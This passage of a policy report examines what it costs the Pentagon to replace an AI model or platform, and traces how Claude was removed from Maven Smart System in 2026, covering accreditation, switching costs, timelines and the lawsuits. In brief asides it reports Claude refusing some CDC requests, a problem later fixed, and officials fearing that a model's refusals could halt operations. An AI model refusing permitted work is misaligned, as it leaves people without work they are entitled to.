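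The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require an independent examination and officers under pressure can still spend 20 seconds on it. The system's records could show what happened if they included how long each officer kept a file open and which sources he consulted. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon keep logs for its own decision-support systems for auditors to examine later.

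## What has to be undone to withdraw or replace a system?

Before an armed force leaves a platform that stores its logs of how officers review targets, it has to copy those logs so that auditors can still use them. This is one of the smaller jobs, and the rest depend on whether the force is replacing a model, replacing the platform or going back to manual work.

| Task | Replacing a model | Replacing the platform | Returning to manual work |
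|---|---|---|---|
| Install another model | Yes | If the new platform uses one | No |
| Rebuild prompts, agents and workflows | Those that use the old model | Nearly all | Staff write manual procedures instead |
| Get security approval | For the model, and perhaps for the changed platform | For the whole platform | For old systems whose approval has lapsed |
| Move the data and the description of how they relate | No | Yes | Records only |
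| End or change contracts | The model supplier's | The platform supplier's | Both |
| Retrain people | In the new model's typical errors | In the new software | In the manual method |
| Revive retired systems | No | No | Often |

### The model and what people built on it

Before officials can remove a model, they have to find out where people use it. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to drop Claude, it was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The Pentagon later ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on those products, according to a Reuters story in the Air Force Times.

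Installing a new model can take minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping models is "simple". But the new model must already run on a cloud that the platform can reach. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the first model on classified networks partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which makes up the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud for military operations. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud and trains it on different chips. Moving a model from one environment to another would undo months of work.

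People familiar with the dispute also told Defense One that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model, check that the replacement worked as expected, and re-examine how they share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.

The prompts, or written instructions to the model, need attention next. One workflow may contain several, and a new model may answer the same prompt in a different format. If the old model returned a plain list of coordinates and the new one puts them in a paragraph, the next step in the workflow may fail to read them.

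Small differences in reliability compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a workflow has five steps. If each works 98 per cent of the time with the old model, the whole chain works about 90 per cent of the time. If each works 95 per cent of the time with the new model, the chain works only about 77 per cent of the time. These rates are invented, but they show why someone has to test the complete workflow as well as the model.

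Two people familiar with MSS told Reuters that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. These are probably the parts that send questions to Claude as they run, since ordinary code that Claude wrote should keep working after Claude is removed. Nobody has published how many such parts there are.

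Users have to rebuild their own tools, because often only the person who made an agent knows what it is supposed to do. The Department of War said in May 2026 that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil. Those agents did not depend on Claude, but if the model there changed, someone would have to decide which ones were worth repairing.

Staff may also add to the work of replacing a system by continuing to build workflows on it, since each new workflow will have to be rebuilt. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create workflows.

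### How a replacement gets approved

A replacement system needs security approval, called accreditation, for each kind of network it will run on. The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Approval at one level does not carry over to the next. For example, the Army's test command was approved to run its data platform at Level 5 from November 2023 but needed a separate approval for Level 6 (U.S. Army, *ATEC Data Mesh achieves authority to operate at DoD Impact Level 6*).

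A commercial cloud service usually needs two approvals. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, grants a provisional authorization, which deals with the risk from the supplier's service. The organisation that will use the service then grants authority to operate, which deals with the risk to its own mission. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) sets out the steps:

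1. A military organisation agrees to sponsor the service. It sends DISA a request and supplies at least two people to help with the review.
2. DISA checks the supplier's first documents, which describe the system's security and the plan for testing it.
3. An independent assessor tests the service. The supplier fixes faults and answers comments, while reviewers from DISA and the sponsor check the evidence.
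4. DISA writes a recommendation, a working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant the provisional authorization. It has an expiry date and may impose conditions.
5. The organisation that will use the service examines the test results and the remaining risks. Its own authorizing official can ask for more tests, set further conditions or refuse.
6. If that official grants authority to operate, the organisation applies for permission to connect.
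7. The supplier then submits vulnerability scans every month and goes through a new assessment every year.

Software that handles raw intelligence needs another approval, because such data usually has a classification that falls under the intelligence community's authority. MSS takes in signals intelligence, so a replacement would probably need this approval.

In *Outpaced*, a study for the research centre CSET, Carroll (2026) found no benchmarks in public or internal government records for how long approvals take, either for the whole process or for single steps. Her account therefore relies on documents and on the experience of people who have been through the process.

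For a new supplier, much of the delay comes before the formal process has properly begun. The supplier and its sponsor have to find an authorizing official with the right authority and enough time. No central directory lists these officials, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. At least one programme found an official with a backlog of over a year. Each official may want different forms, and some keep them on websites that outsiders cannot open.

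Choosing the security measures can cause further delay. The government's catalogue contains more than 1,000, of which several hundred usually apply to a military system. Some officials accept a small set of critical measures at first, while others want all the measures in place before they approve a system. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 of its own projects. The projects took up to 36 months, and more than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. The sample is small and comes from one firm, so it is a poor guide to the typical case.

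Authorizing officials have reasons to be cautious. One official may have only a handful of staff and be responsible for hundreds of systems. The law holds officials accountable for protecting data, but they have rarely had to answer for delays. But delay can be dangerous too. A former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while corrections awaited approval.

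The government has started to put more weight on speed. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines, a way to appeal against delays and written reasons for them. These rules do not bind the intelligence community's own officials. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has also created a team that can waive requirements not set by law. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer wants officials to reuse each other's approvals much more. Officials have been allowed to do this for years, but Carroll found that they often start from scratch because they cannot find or open the earlier files.

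### Minutes or 18 months?

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The source close to Palantir who called the exchange simple was describing a different task, so both can be right.

The Palantir source was talking about changing one component of an already approved platform. The DoD CIO's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains that a model can sometimes inherit security measures from the infrastructure beneath it. Carroll says that an approved platform, such as Palantir's Foundry, can supply more than 80 per cent of the measures needed by an application designed for it. If 400 measures applied, fewer than 80 would remain. A model designed for commercial customers might inherit fewer of them.

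Saunders was talking about a whole system. A new platform can inherit some protection from its cloud provider, but it still needs its own review, and its supplier may have to find a sponsor first.

The owner of an approved system has to document significant changes and may have to submit them for review, but Carroll says that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. So one official might treat a new language model as a routine update, while another might want to reassess the platform. The guide from the DoD's chief information officer (CIO) is clear only that AI systems are not exempt from assessment and authorization.

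People also measure the time from different starting points. Programme managers count from the day the contract is awarded, authorizing officials from the day they receive a complete file, and contractors from the day they learn the requirements. An engineer who counts only the installation will give a much lower figure than any of them.

| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Time | Possible interest |
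|---|---|---|---|
| Source close to Palantir | Exchanging a model in an existing platform | "Simple" | Palantir gains if buyers think its platform can outlast any model |
| Newer AI suppliers | Getting onto secret and top-secret networks | Under 3 months, down from 18 or longer | They want military customers |
| Unnamed people familiar with the dispute | Regaining a comparable model | 3 months or longer | A long estimate helped Anthropic's case |
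| The same people | Replacing the full capability | 12 months or longer | As above |
| Joe Saunders, RunSafe Security | Certifying a new system in place of an old one | 12 to 18 months | Contractors may earn money from a transition |
| Cameron Stanley, Pentagon AI chief | From a call for proposals to approval | Could be 18 months | His office runs the existing system |

The shorter estimate from newer suppliers comes from another Reuters story, KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. If that estimate is accurate, Saunders's figure may already be too high for some products. The suppliers did not say which steps had become faster, and a product available on a classified network may still not work inside MSS.

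An announcement can make a model seem available before it is. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on secret and top-secret networks. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' products were "now approved" for both. The Pentagon's release said only that the companies would provide resources to deploy them. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would be available.

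Emil Michael, who was responsible for replacing Claude, predicted that disruption would be "minimal" because "the workflows are very similar", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. He had a strong interest in reassuring commanders and showing Anthropic that the department could manage without it. His argument is plausible for an analyst who types questions into a chat window, but weaker for a workflow that passes a model's answers to other software.

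The Pentagon wants replacing models to become routine. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as calling this "a primary procurement criterion". The rule would give engineers regular practice in changing models, but it would also require retesting workflows each time, because even a new version from the same supplier can break a prompt.

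### Data, contracts and the cost of leaving

Replacing the platform means moving both its records and its description of how they relate to each other, which Palantir calls an ontology. One database might list a missile launcher, another the brigade it belongs to, and a third last week's image of it. The description links all three records to the same launcher and defines who may see each record and which actions a user may take.

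If the Pentagon exported the three databases without this description, the new supplier would have to work out the connections again. Engineers would need help from people who know the data. They would also have to test the permissions carefully, because a mistake could show secret material to someone who isn't allowed to see it or hide a warning from someone who needs it.

So the department needs to own its data and have a contractual right to the description in a form that another company can use. Forecast International notes that the January strategy calls for interfaces and documentation that let the department replace components "without prime contractor support". Nothing public shows whether MSS meets this standard.

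The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly found weaknesses in how the Pentagon buys intellectual-property rights, although it was examining weapon systems, not AI platforms. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2021), GAO noted that it had reported for three decades that insufficient intellectual property, including software and technical data, can reduce readiness and raise costs. None of the five programmes in GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) fully met the Pentagon's requirements for an intellectual-property strategy, according to MeriTalk's *GAO DOD Struggles to Manage Weapon System IP*.

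The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) had similar results. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Flags Gaps in Air Force’s Data License Use* reports that one programme office had defined and documented what it needed, but three others could not show how they had validated their needs. No public audit appears to cover MSS. Given this record, the department may not have bought everything it would need to leave Palantir.

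Cloud providers may also charge customers for transferring data out when they move to another provider. HSToday reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon had negotiated some discounts but could not track these fees across the department. GAO also found that some software licences limit or prevent use on another provider's cloud, and that the Pentagon's guidance did not address how to reduce the effects of these restrictions.

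Economists call all these expenses switching costs, and they affect a buyer even if it never leaves. Suppose leaving a platform would cost $300 million, a rival product is just as good, and the buyer will need one or the other for four years. The buyer saves money by switching only if the rival is more than $75 million a year cheaper. A supplier that knows this can charge up to $75 million a year more than the rival and keep the customer. It could also respond slowly to complaints with less risk of losing the customer.

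Every new workflow and trained user makes leaving more expensive, so a rival has to offer more each year to win the same customer. The supplier's power is still limited, because a rival may pay for part of the move to win the contract, and a company that overcharges the Pentagon may lose other government work. The calculation also leaves out the performance lost during a changeover, which is hard to put a dollar figure on in peacetime and much harder in a war.

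The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over conditions of use, not because of this commercial logic, and it had to pay the switching costs whether or not the replacement was better or cheaper. The order also went beyond Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million. In its briefing *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft expected defence contractors to have to certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows. A company that had used Claude to write or check software would have to make its own inventory and find its own substitute.

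### Retraining and the timetable

If all 100,000 MSS users had to retrain on a new platform with an eight-hour course, the same length as the Army's current MSS course, the training would take 800,000 hours. That is 400 working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

The figure measures staff time, not elapsed time. At 20 people per class, the Pentagon would need 5,000 classes. If 100 instructors each taught one class a day, they would finish in 50 working days. The instructors would have to learn the new platform first, and units could not send everyone at once.

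A new model would probably require much less user training. Giving 100,000 users a one-hour lesson on its typical errors would take 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, and the total could be lower because many MSS users may not use a language model. Neither figure includes what people have to learn on the job.

The time needed to replace a system depends partly on whether the work can overlap. Suppose accreditation takes 12 months, rebuilding the workflows takes four and retraining takes two. The replacement takes 18 months if each job has to wait for the one before, but 12 if all three can run at the same time.

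| Time for accreditation | One job after another | Rebuild during accreditation, then retrain | All at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The middle arrangement is probably the most realistic. Engineers can rebuild workflows on a test copy before the replacement is approved for classified data. But the test copy also needs authorization, as Carroll points out, and security reviewers may demand changes that break finished work. Retraining can start early only if the software is nearly complete, and people who finish a course ten months before they can use the product will forget much of what they learned.

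When accreditation is fast, rebuilding takes the longest, so even faster approval would do little to shorten the changeover. Better records of what each workflow does could save weeks. In the middle column, the three-month case comes to six months, the same as Hegseth's deadline for Claude. The Pentagon missed that deadline, and Lauren Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are not plug-and-play, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

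The illustration assumes that enough people are available for all three jobs. In practice, the same few experts may have to answer the security reviewers' questions, rebuild the workflows and teach the courses. They could then do less of this work in parallel, and the total would move back towards 18 months.

### Going back, and what may be gone

Returning to manual work avoids most of this, if the manual method still exists. An official told Reuters that after the order against Claude, staff were doing some tasks, such as searching large data sets, in Microsoft Excel. This was slower, but the Pentagon already had Excel on its computers and people knew how to use it.

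Reviving a retired system is harder. Authority to operate typically lasts one to three years, so a system switched off in 2025 would probably have no valid approval by 2028. It would also have missed security updates, and the authorizing official would have good reason to refuse to renew approval until the system had them.

A retired system's connections to its data feeds may also have stopped working. Each connection relies on an interface, the code through which two systems exchange data, and someone has to update it whenever either system changes its data format. Once a system is retired, the owners of the feeds have no reason to do this. Engineers can write new interfaces if they have the documentation and the rights to the software, but without these, building a new system may be cheaper.

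Knowledge that nobody wrote down is the loss most likely to be permanent. The people who ran an old system may know why it ignored a certain radar feed at night, or which database was usually a week out of date. The Pentagon might persuade some of them to come back, but others will have retired or forgotten. Workflows can be lost in the same way, since an AI agent whose builder has left may be impossible to reproduce even if the prompts survive.

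A force can recover manual skills as long as somebody can still teach them. Ten experienced targeting officers could train a hundred more over a year or two, but a force with no experienced officers would have to start from manuals and borrow instructors from an ally. During a war, a force would effectively have to do without any skill that takes two years to rebuild.

Removing a system can be hard to reverse. Officials and contractors told Reuters in 2026 that they had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them return to it if the Pentagon reinstated it. The second option means keeping the old prompts, settings and test results, which costs little. Keeping the interfaces and approvals up to date as well would cost more, while the product was still banned.

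## What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had done so. MSS stayed in service throughout, and only the model inside it had to change. People inside and outside the department still disagree about when Claude left MSS and whether the Pentagon has stopped using it entirely.

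### Onto classified networks

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in June 2024 Anthropic claimed to be the first company to put a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) on classified government networks. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

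According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic the clearance it needed to support top-secret projects after an 18-month review. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. A month later the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic its two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million.

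Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. A monitoring function gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the function could not block anything.

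The Pentagon granted the clearance with both prohibitions in place, and its own records identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

### "All lawful uses"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language by email from December until early March.

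Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that both categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a supplier over each use.

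The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should set the limits and what "autonomous" and "surveillance" meant.

In early January, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that made the dispute worse. The official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude was involved. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this and said the company had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

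Michael saw the question as a threat to the Pentagon's access. He recalled wondering what would happen if a guardrail or refusal stopped the software during the next operation (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He took this worry to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they might have no alternative to one supplier.

The court record suggests that this worry was partly misplaced. Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once it was running in a national security system, so it could not have switched the model off during a raid. But the model might still have refused a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

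Before anyone ordered Claude's removal, officials expected it to be difficult. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Another official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", as Fortune (2026) relays, and that the Pentagon would punish Anthropic for forcing it to act. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

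### The order and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. The Pentagon did have other vendors for unclassified work, but until recently Claude had been the only model authorised for classified systems. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

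Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service" (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The war with Iran began on 28 February.

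Sources date the designation differently because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February. He made the formal determination on 3 March, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March and announced this on 5 March.

The instructions to contractors also changed within days. Hegseth first said that no company doing business with the armed forces could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Lockheed Martin said it would look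 to other suppliers but expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single language model for any of its work.

### Users during the war

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war, as Trump's order allowed. According to a BBC report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, analysts and officials fed satellite images and drone footage from MSS into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

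An expert told Reuters that this continued use was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude. But it is weaker evidence that the Pentagon could not manage without Claude. Staff were allowed to keep using it for six months, and they would have had little reason to give up a familiar tool in the first week of a war, even if a good substitute had been ready.

The most detailed account of how users responded is a 19 March Reuters story in the Air Force Times. One official considered the change wasteful but said staff were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff had gone back to Excel, and others were delaying the change so they could keep building workflows. Developers were unhappy about losing agents they had made to sift through data.

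Many of them also preferred Claude. An IT contractor said the department's career technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". He thought Claude was the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Another senior official sympathised with developers who had lost Claude Code but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

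Some people delayed removing Claude because they expected the order to be temporary. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to remove it slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Some contractors considered keeping the ability to switch back to Claude in case of a settlement.

Waiting was a reasonable bet. Suppose an office would spend $1 million moving to another model, and the chance of a settlement within six months was 50 per cent. Waiting would save it an average of $500,000 in wasted work, although it might have to pay more for a rushed move if the talks failed. The Pentagon itself encouraged hopes of a settlement. Right after the designation, it was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

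These accounts are different kinds of evidence about dependence. The analyst who returned to Excel had a fallback, though a slow one. The information officer who waited for a settlement may have been able to stop using Claude at any time. Someone halfway through building a workflow was harder to move off Claude. Reuters could not say how many people were in each position, and its sources spoke less than three weeks into the phase-out.

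### The replacements

OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified work within hours of Trump's order. Michael said he wanted every major company on the same terms, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six others. Signing agreements could not erase Claude's lead, which Michael attributed to Anthropic sending its own engineers to work alongside its customers and to its rivals pursuing such customers less aggressively.

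A former senior defence official told the BBC there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools when Hegseth first gave the order. Two people familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI said OpenAI's tools had become more common in some parts of the department by the autumn.

Michael gave a much more favourable account on 10 September. He told reporters, including Vincent, that MSS users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He offered no test results or survey, and he was responsible for the change. If the users were comparing the latest ChatGPT with an older version of Claude, their preference would be weak evidence of which company's current model was better.

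His claim about Grok and the contractor's complaint in March can both be true, because a model can be fast but inconsistent. If users ask each question three times to check whether the answers agree, a model that answers three times as quickly saves them no time. Grok may also have improved in the six months between the two remarks.

A better comparison would give both models the same set of real MSS tasks, count the correct answers and serious omissions, and measure how long users spent checking. The Pentagon may have done this privately. There is no known public measure of how much performance it lost or gained during the change, so both the favourable and unfavourable accounts rest on the impressions of people who mostly had a stake in the matter.

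The new suppliers may not have accepted unlimited use either. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits seem similar to the two exceptions Anthropic refused to give up, though the contracts may differ in who decides whether a particular use is forbidden. If they don't differ in substance, the Pentagon changed suppliers without getting rid of the conditions it objected to.

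### When did Claude leave Maven?

The six months ended on 27 August with no announcement that the Pentagon had finished removing Claude. In early September, the administration was sending mixed messages about whether it wanted Anthropic back, and on 3 September Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that it was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

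Officials and other sources have since given four accounts of what was still in use:

| Date | Source | Account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% had moved, including all MSS and Palantir work "months ago" | Whether he was counting systems, users or amount of use |
| Late September | People familiar with the matter, to the BBC | The Pentagon still used Claude for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran | How much of this went through MSS |
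| 5 October | Pentagon official | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | The day on which use ended |
| 20 November | Emil Michael, on CNBC | No use for "war activities", the supply chain or things Anthropic refuses to do | Whether any other use continues |

The BBC's account seems to contradict Michael's statement that MSS no longer depended on Claude. Several of the BBC's sources said that Claude was part of MSS and that people used it there for intelligence work. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, also assumed that the difficulty of removing Claude from MSS explained much of the delay.

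But the BBC gave a clear date only for the department's use of Claude in general. It reported that people used Claude through MSS but did not say whether they were still doing so in the last week of September. Its sources included former officials and contractors, and one had learned about MSS from a demonstration Palantir gave earlier in the year. Some of them may have been describing how the system worked before the change.

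Both accounts could also be accurate if Palantir had made another model the default in MSS while some commands kept older workflows that called Claude. Michael might have counted MSS as moved, while an analyst using one of those workflows would have said that Claude was still in use. Records of which model answered each request would settle the question, but the Pentagon has not published any.

The figure of 90 per cent is compatible with continued heavy use of Claude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon used Claude for 100 tasks, of which 90 generated ten requests a day each and ten generated 500 each. Once staff had moved the 90 smaller tasks off Claude, Michael could correctly say that 90 per cent of the tasks had moved, but Claude would still be answering 5,000 of the 5,900 daily requests, or about 85 per cent. An official's progress report and a busy analyst's experience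 could therefore differ without either person being wrong.

The official statement was a reply to a question from the BBC, whose reporters had heard that Claude was still widely used. A spokesperson repeated the statement to MeriTalk. Neither outlet reported a reason for the delay.

Michael's later remarks make the statement less clear. On 20 November, a CNBC journalist asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", before listing the other exclusions. The quotation comes from a repost on the site Freedom Bunker, which is less reliable than a recording. If it is accurate, he did not say whether any use continued.

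He also said Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management" and weapons development. The court record shows narrower restrictions, with Anthropic insisting on only two exceptions. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

While some Pentagon officials were trying to remove one Anthropic model, others were taking up the company's newer Mythos models. One of the BBC's sources said that employees used Mythos "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Michael had told CNBC in May that Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, was a separate, government-wide matter.

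### Why it took seven months

Replacing Claude went faster than some people had predicted, with the longest estimates at a year or more. It helped that the president and the secretary gave a direct order, rival companies wanted the business, and MSS did not have to change.

Anthropic's cooperation also made the withdrawal easier. The company offered assistance, and Amodei said in March that he did not want to deprive soldiers of important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". The Pentagon also required it to keep providing Claude during the phase-out. If a supplier went bankrupt or withdrew its product overnight, the Pentagon would have no time for an orderly change, so the 220 days are a poor guide to how the armed forces would cope with a sudden loss.

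Other conditions slowed the work. The war gave analysts more to do and made it more dangerous to experiment with unfamiliar tools. Staff hoped for a settlement, and for much of the period nobody knew how the courts would rule. A military that replaced a model in peacetime, with users who wanted the new one, might finish sooner.

Michael gave the 90 per cent figure 195 days after the order. At a steady pace, the work would then have finished after about 217 days, on 2 October, close to the date of the announcement. This suggests that the Pentagon was somewhat slow from the start, rather than stuck on a few difficult systems at the end. To meet the August deadline at a steady pace, it would have needed to reach 90 per cent by about 9 August. The calculation is rough, because Michael's figure was an estimate and such work seldom proceeds evenly.

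MSS continued to gain users while Claude, its first language model, was being removed. Many of the new users may have wanted the shared map and the data and seldom used Claude. The growth suggests that the Pentagon relied more on the platform than on the model, though user counts are weak evidence of reliance on either.

Nobody has published how much the department, Palantir and other contractors spent on removing Claude, how many hours of work it took, or how many agents users abandoned because they were not worth rebuilding. These losses may be small for each person but add up to a large total across the department.

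### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early decision | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on almost all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
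| Effect | Contractors may do other business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contract work |

The California ruling came on the day the six months ended. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three disputed actions.

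The government first claimed that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after the Pentagon deployed them. It then backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted this, since Hegseth had threatened to force the company to provide its services days before calling it a danger.

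Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, but that the much wider penalties were illegal.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a broader view of how a supplier can influence a model. The majority accepted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis that criticises the decision. But the majority found it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, and held that the law did not require the Pentagon to show malicious intent.

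Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, which he called a "deeply sobering prospect" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court concluded that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not to retaliate against Anthropic for its opinions.

Every company that supplies a model can train and update it, including those that replaced Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore still depends on its suppliers in the way the court described. The majority also relied on circumstances specific to this case, such as the refusals and Anthropic's stated disagreements with the department. Critics of the ruling respond that Anthropic had fixed the refusals and that disagreeing with the department is not sabotage.

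The appeals judges accepted that the outbreak of the war made the designation urgent enough to excuse the lack of earlier notice. But analysts saw the war as a reason to keep Claude, and the Pentagon let them keep it for months. The majority was not persuaded that this continued use undermined the claim of urgency, because it regarded the government's remaining work with Anthropic as limited.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

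Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

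Full courts rarely grant such petitions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition appears to be public as of early December 2026.

If Anthropic won, the designation would no longer prevent contractors from using Claude in military work, but the Pentagon would not have to start using it again. That decision would be up to the department's leaders, whose views have been hard to predict. Trump called Amodei "great" and "fantastic" after meeting him at the White House shortly before the October announcement, and seven weeks later Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. By then, staff had probably rewritten many of the workflows built for Claude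 and would have to change them again if it returned.

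## What do other withdrawals and refusals show?

The Pentagon chose to give up Claude, and its supplier offered to help. Other armed forces have lost a service because the supplier or a foreign government ended it, in one case overnight. Some have refused to buy such software.

| Case | Who ended the service | What the user relied on | How long it took | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
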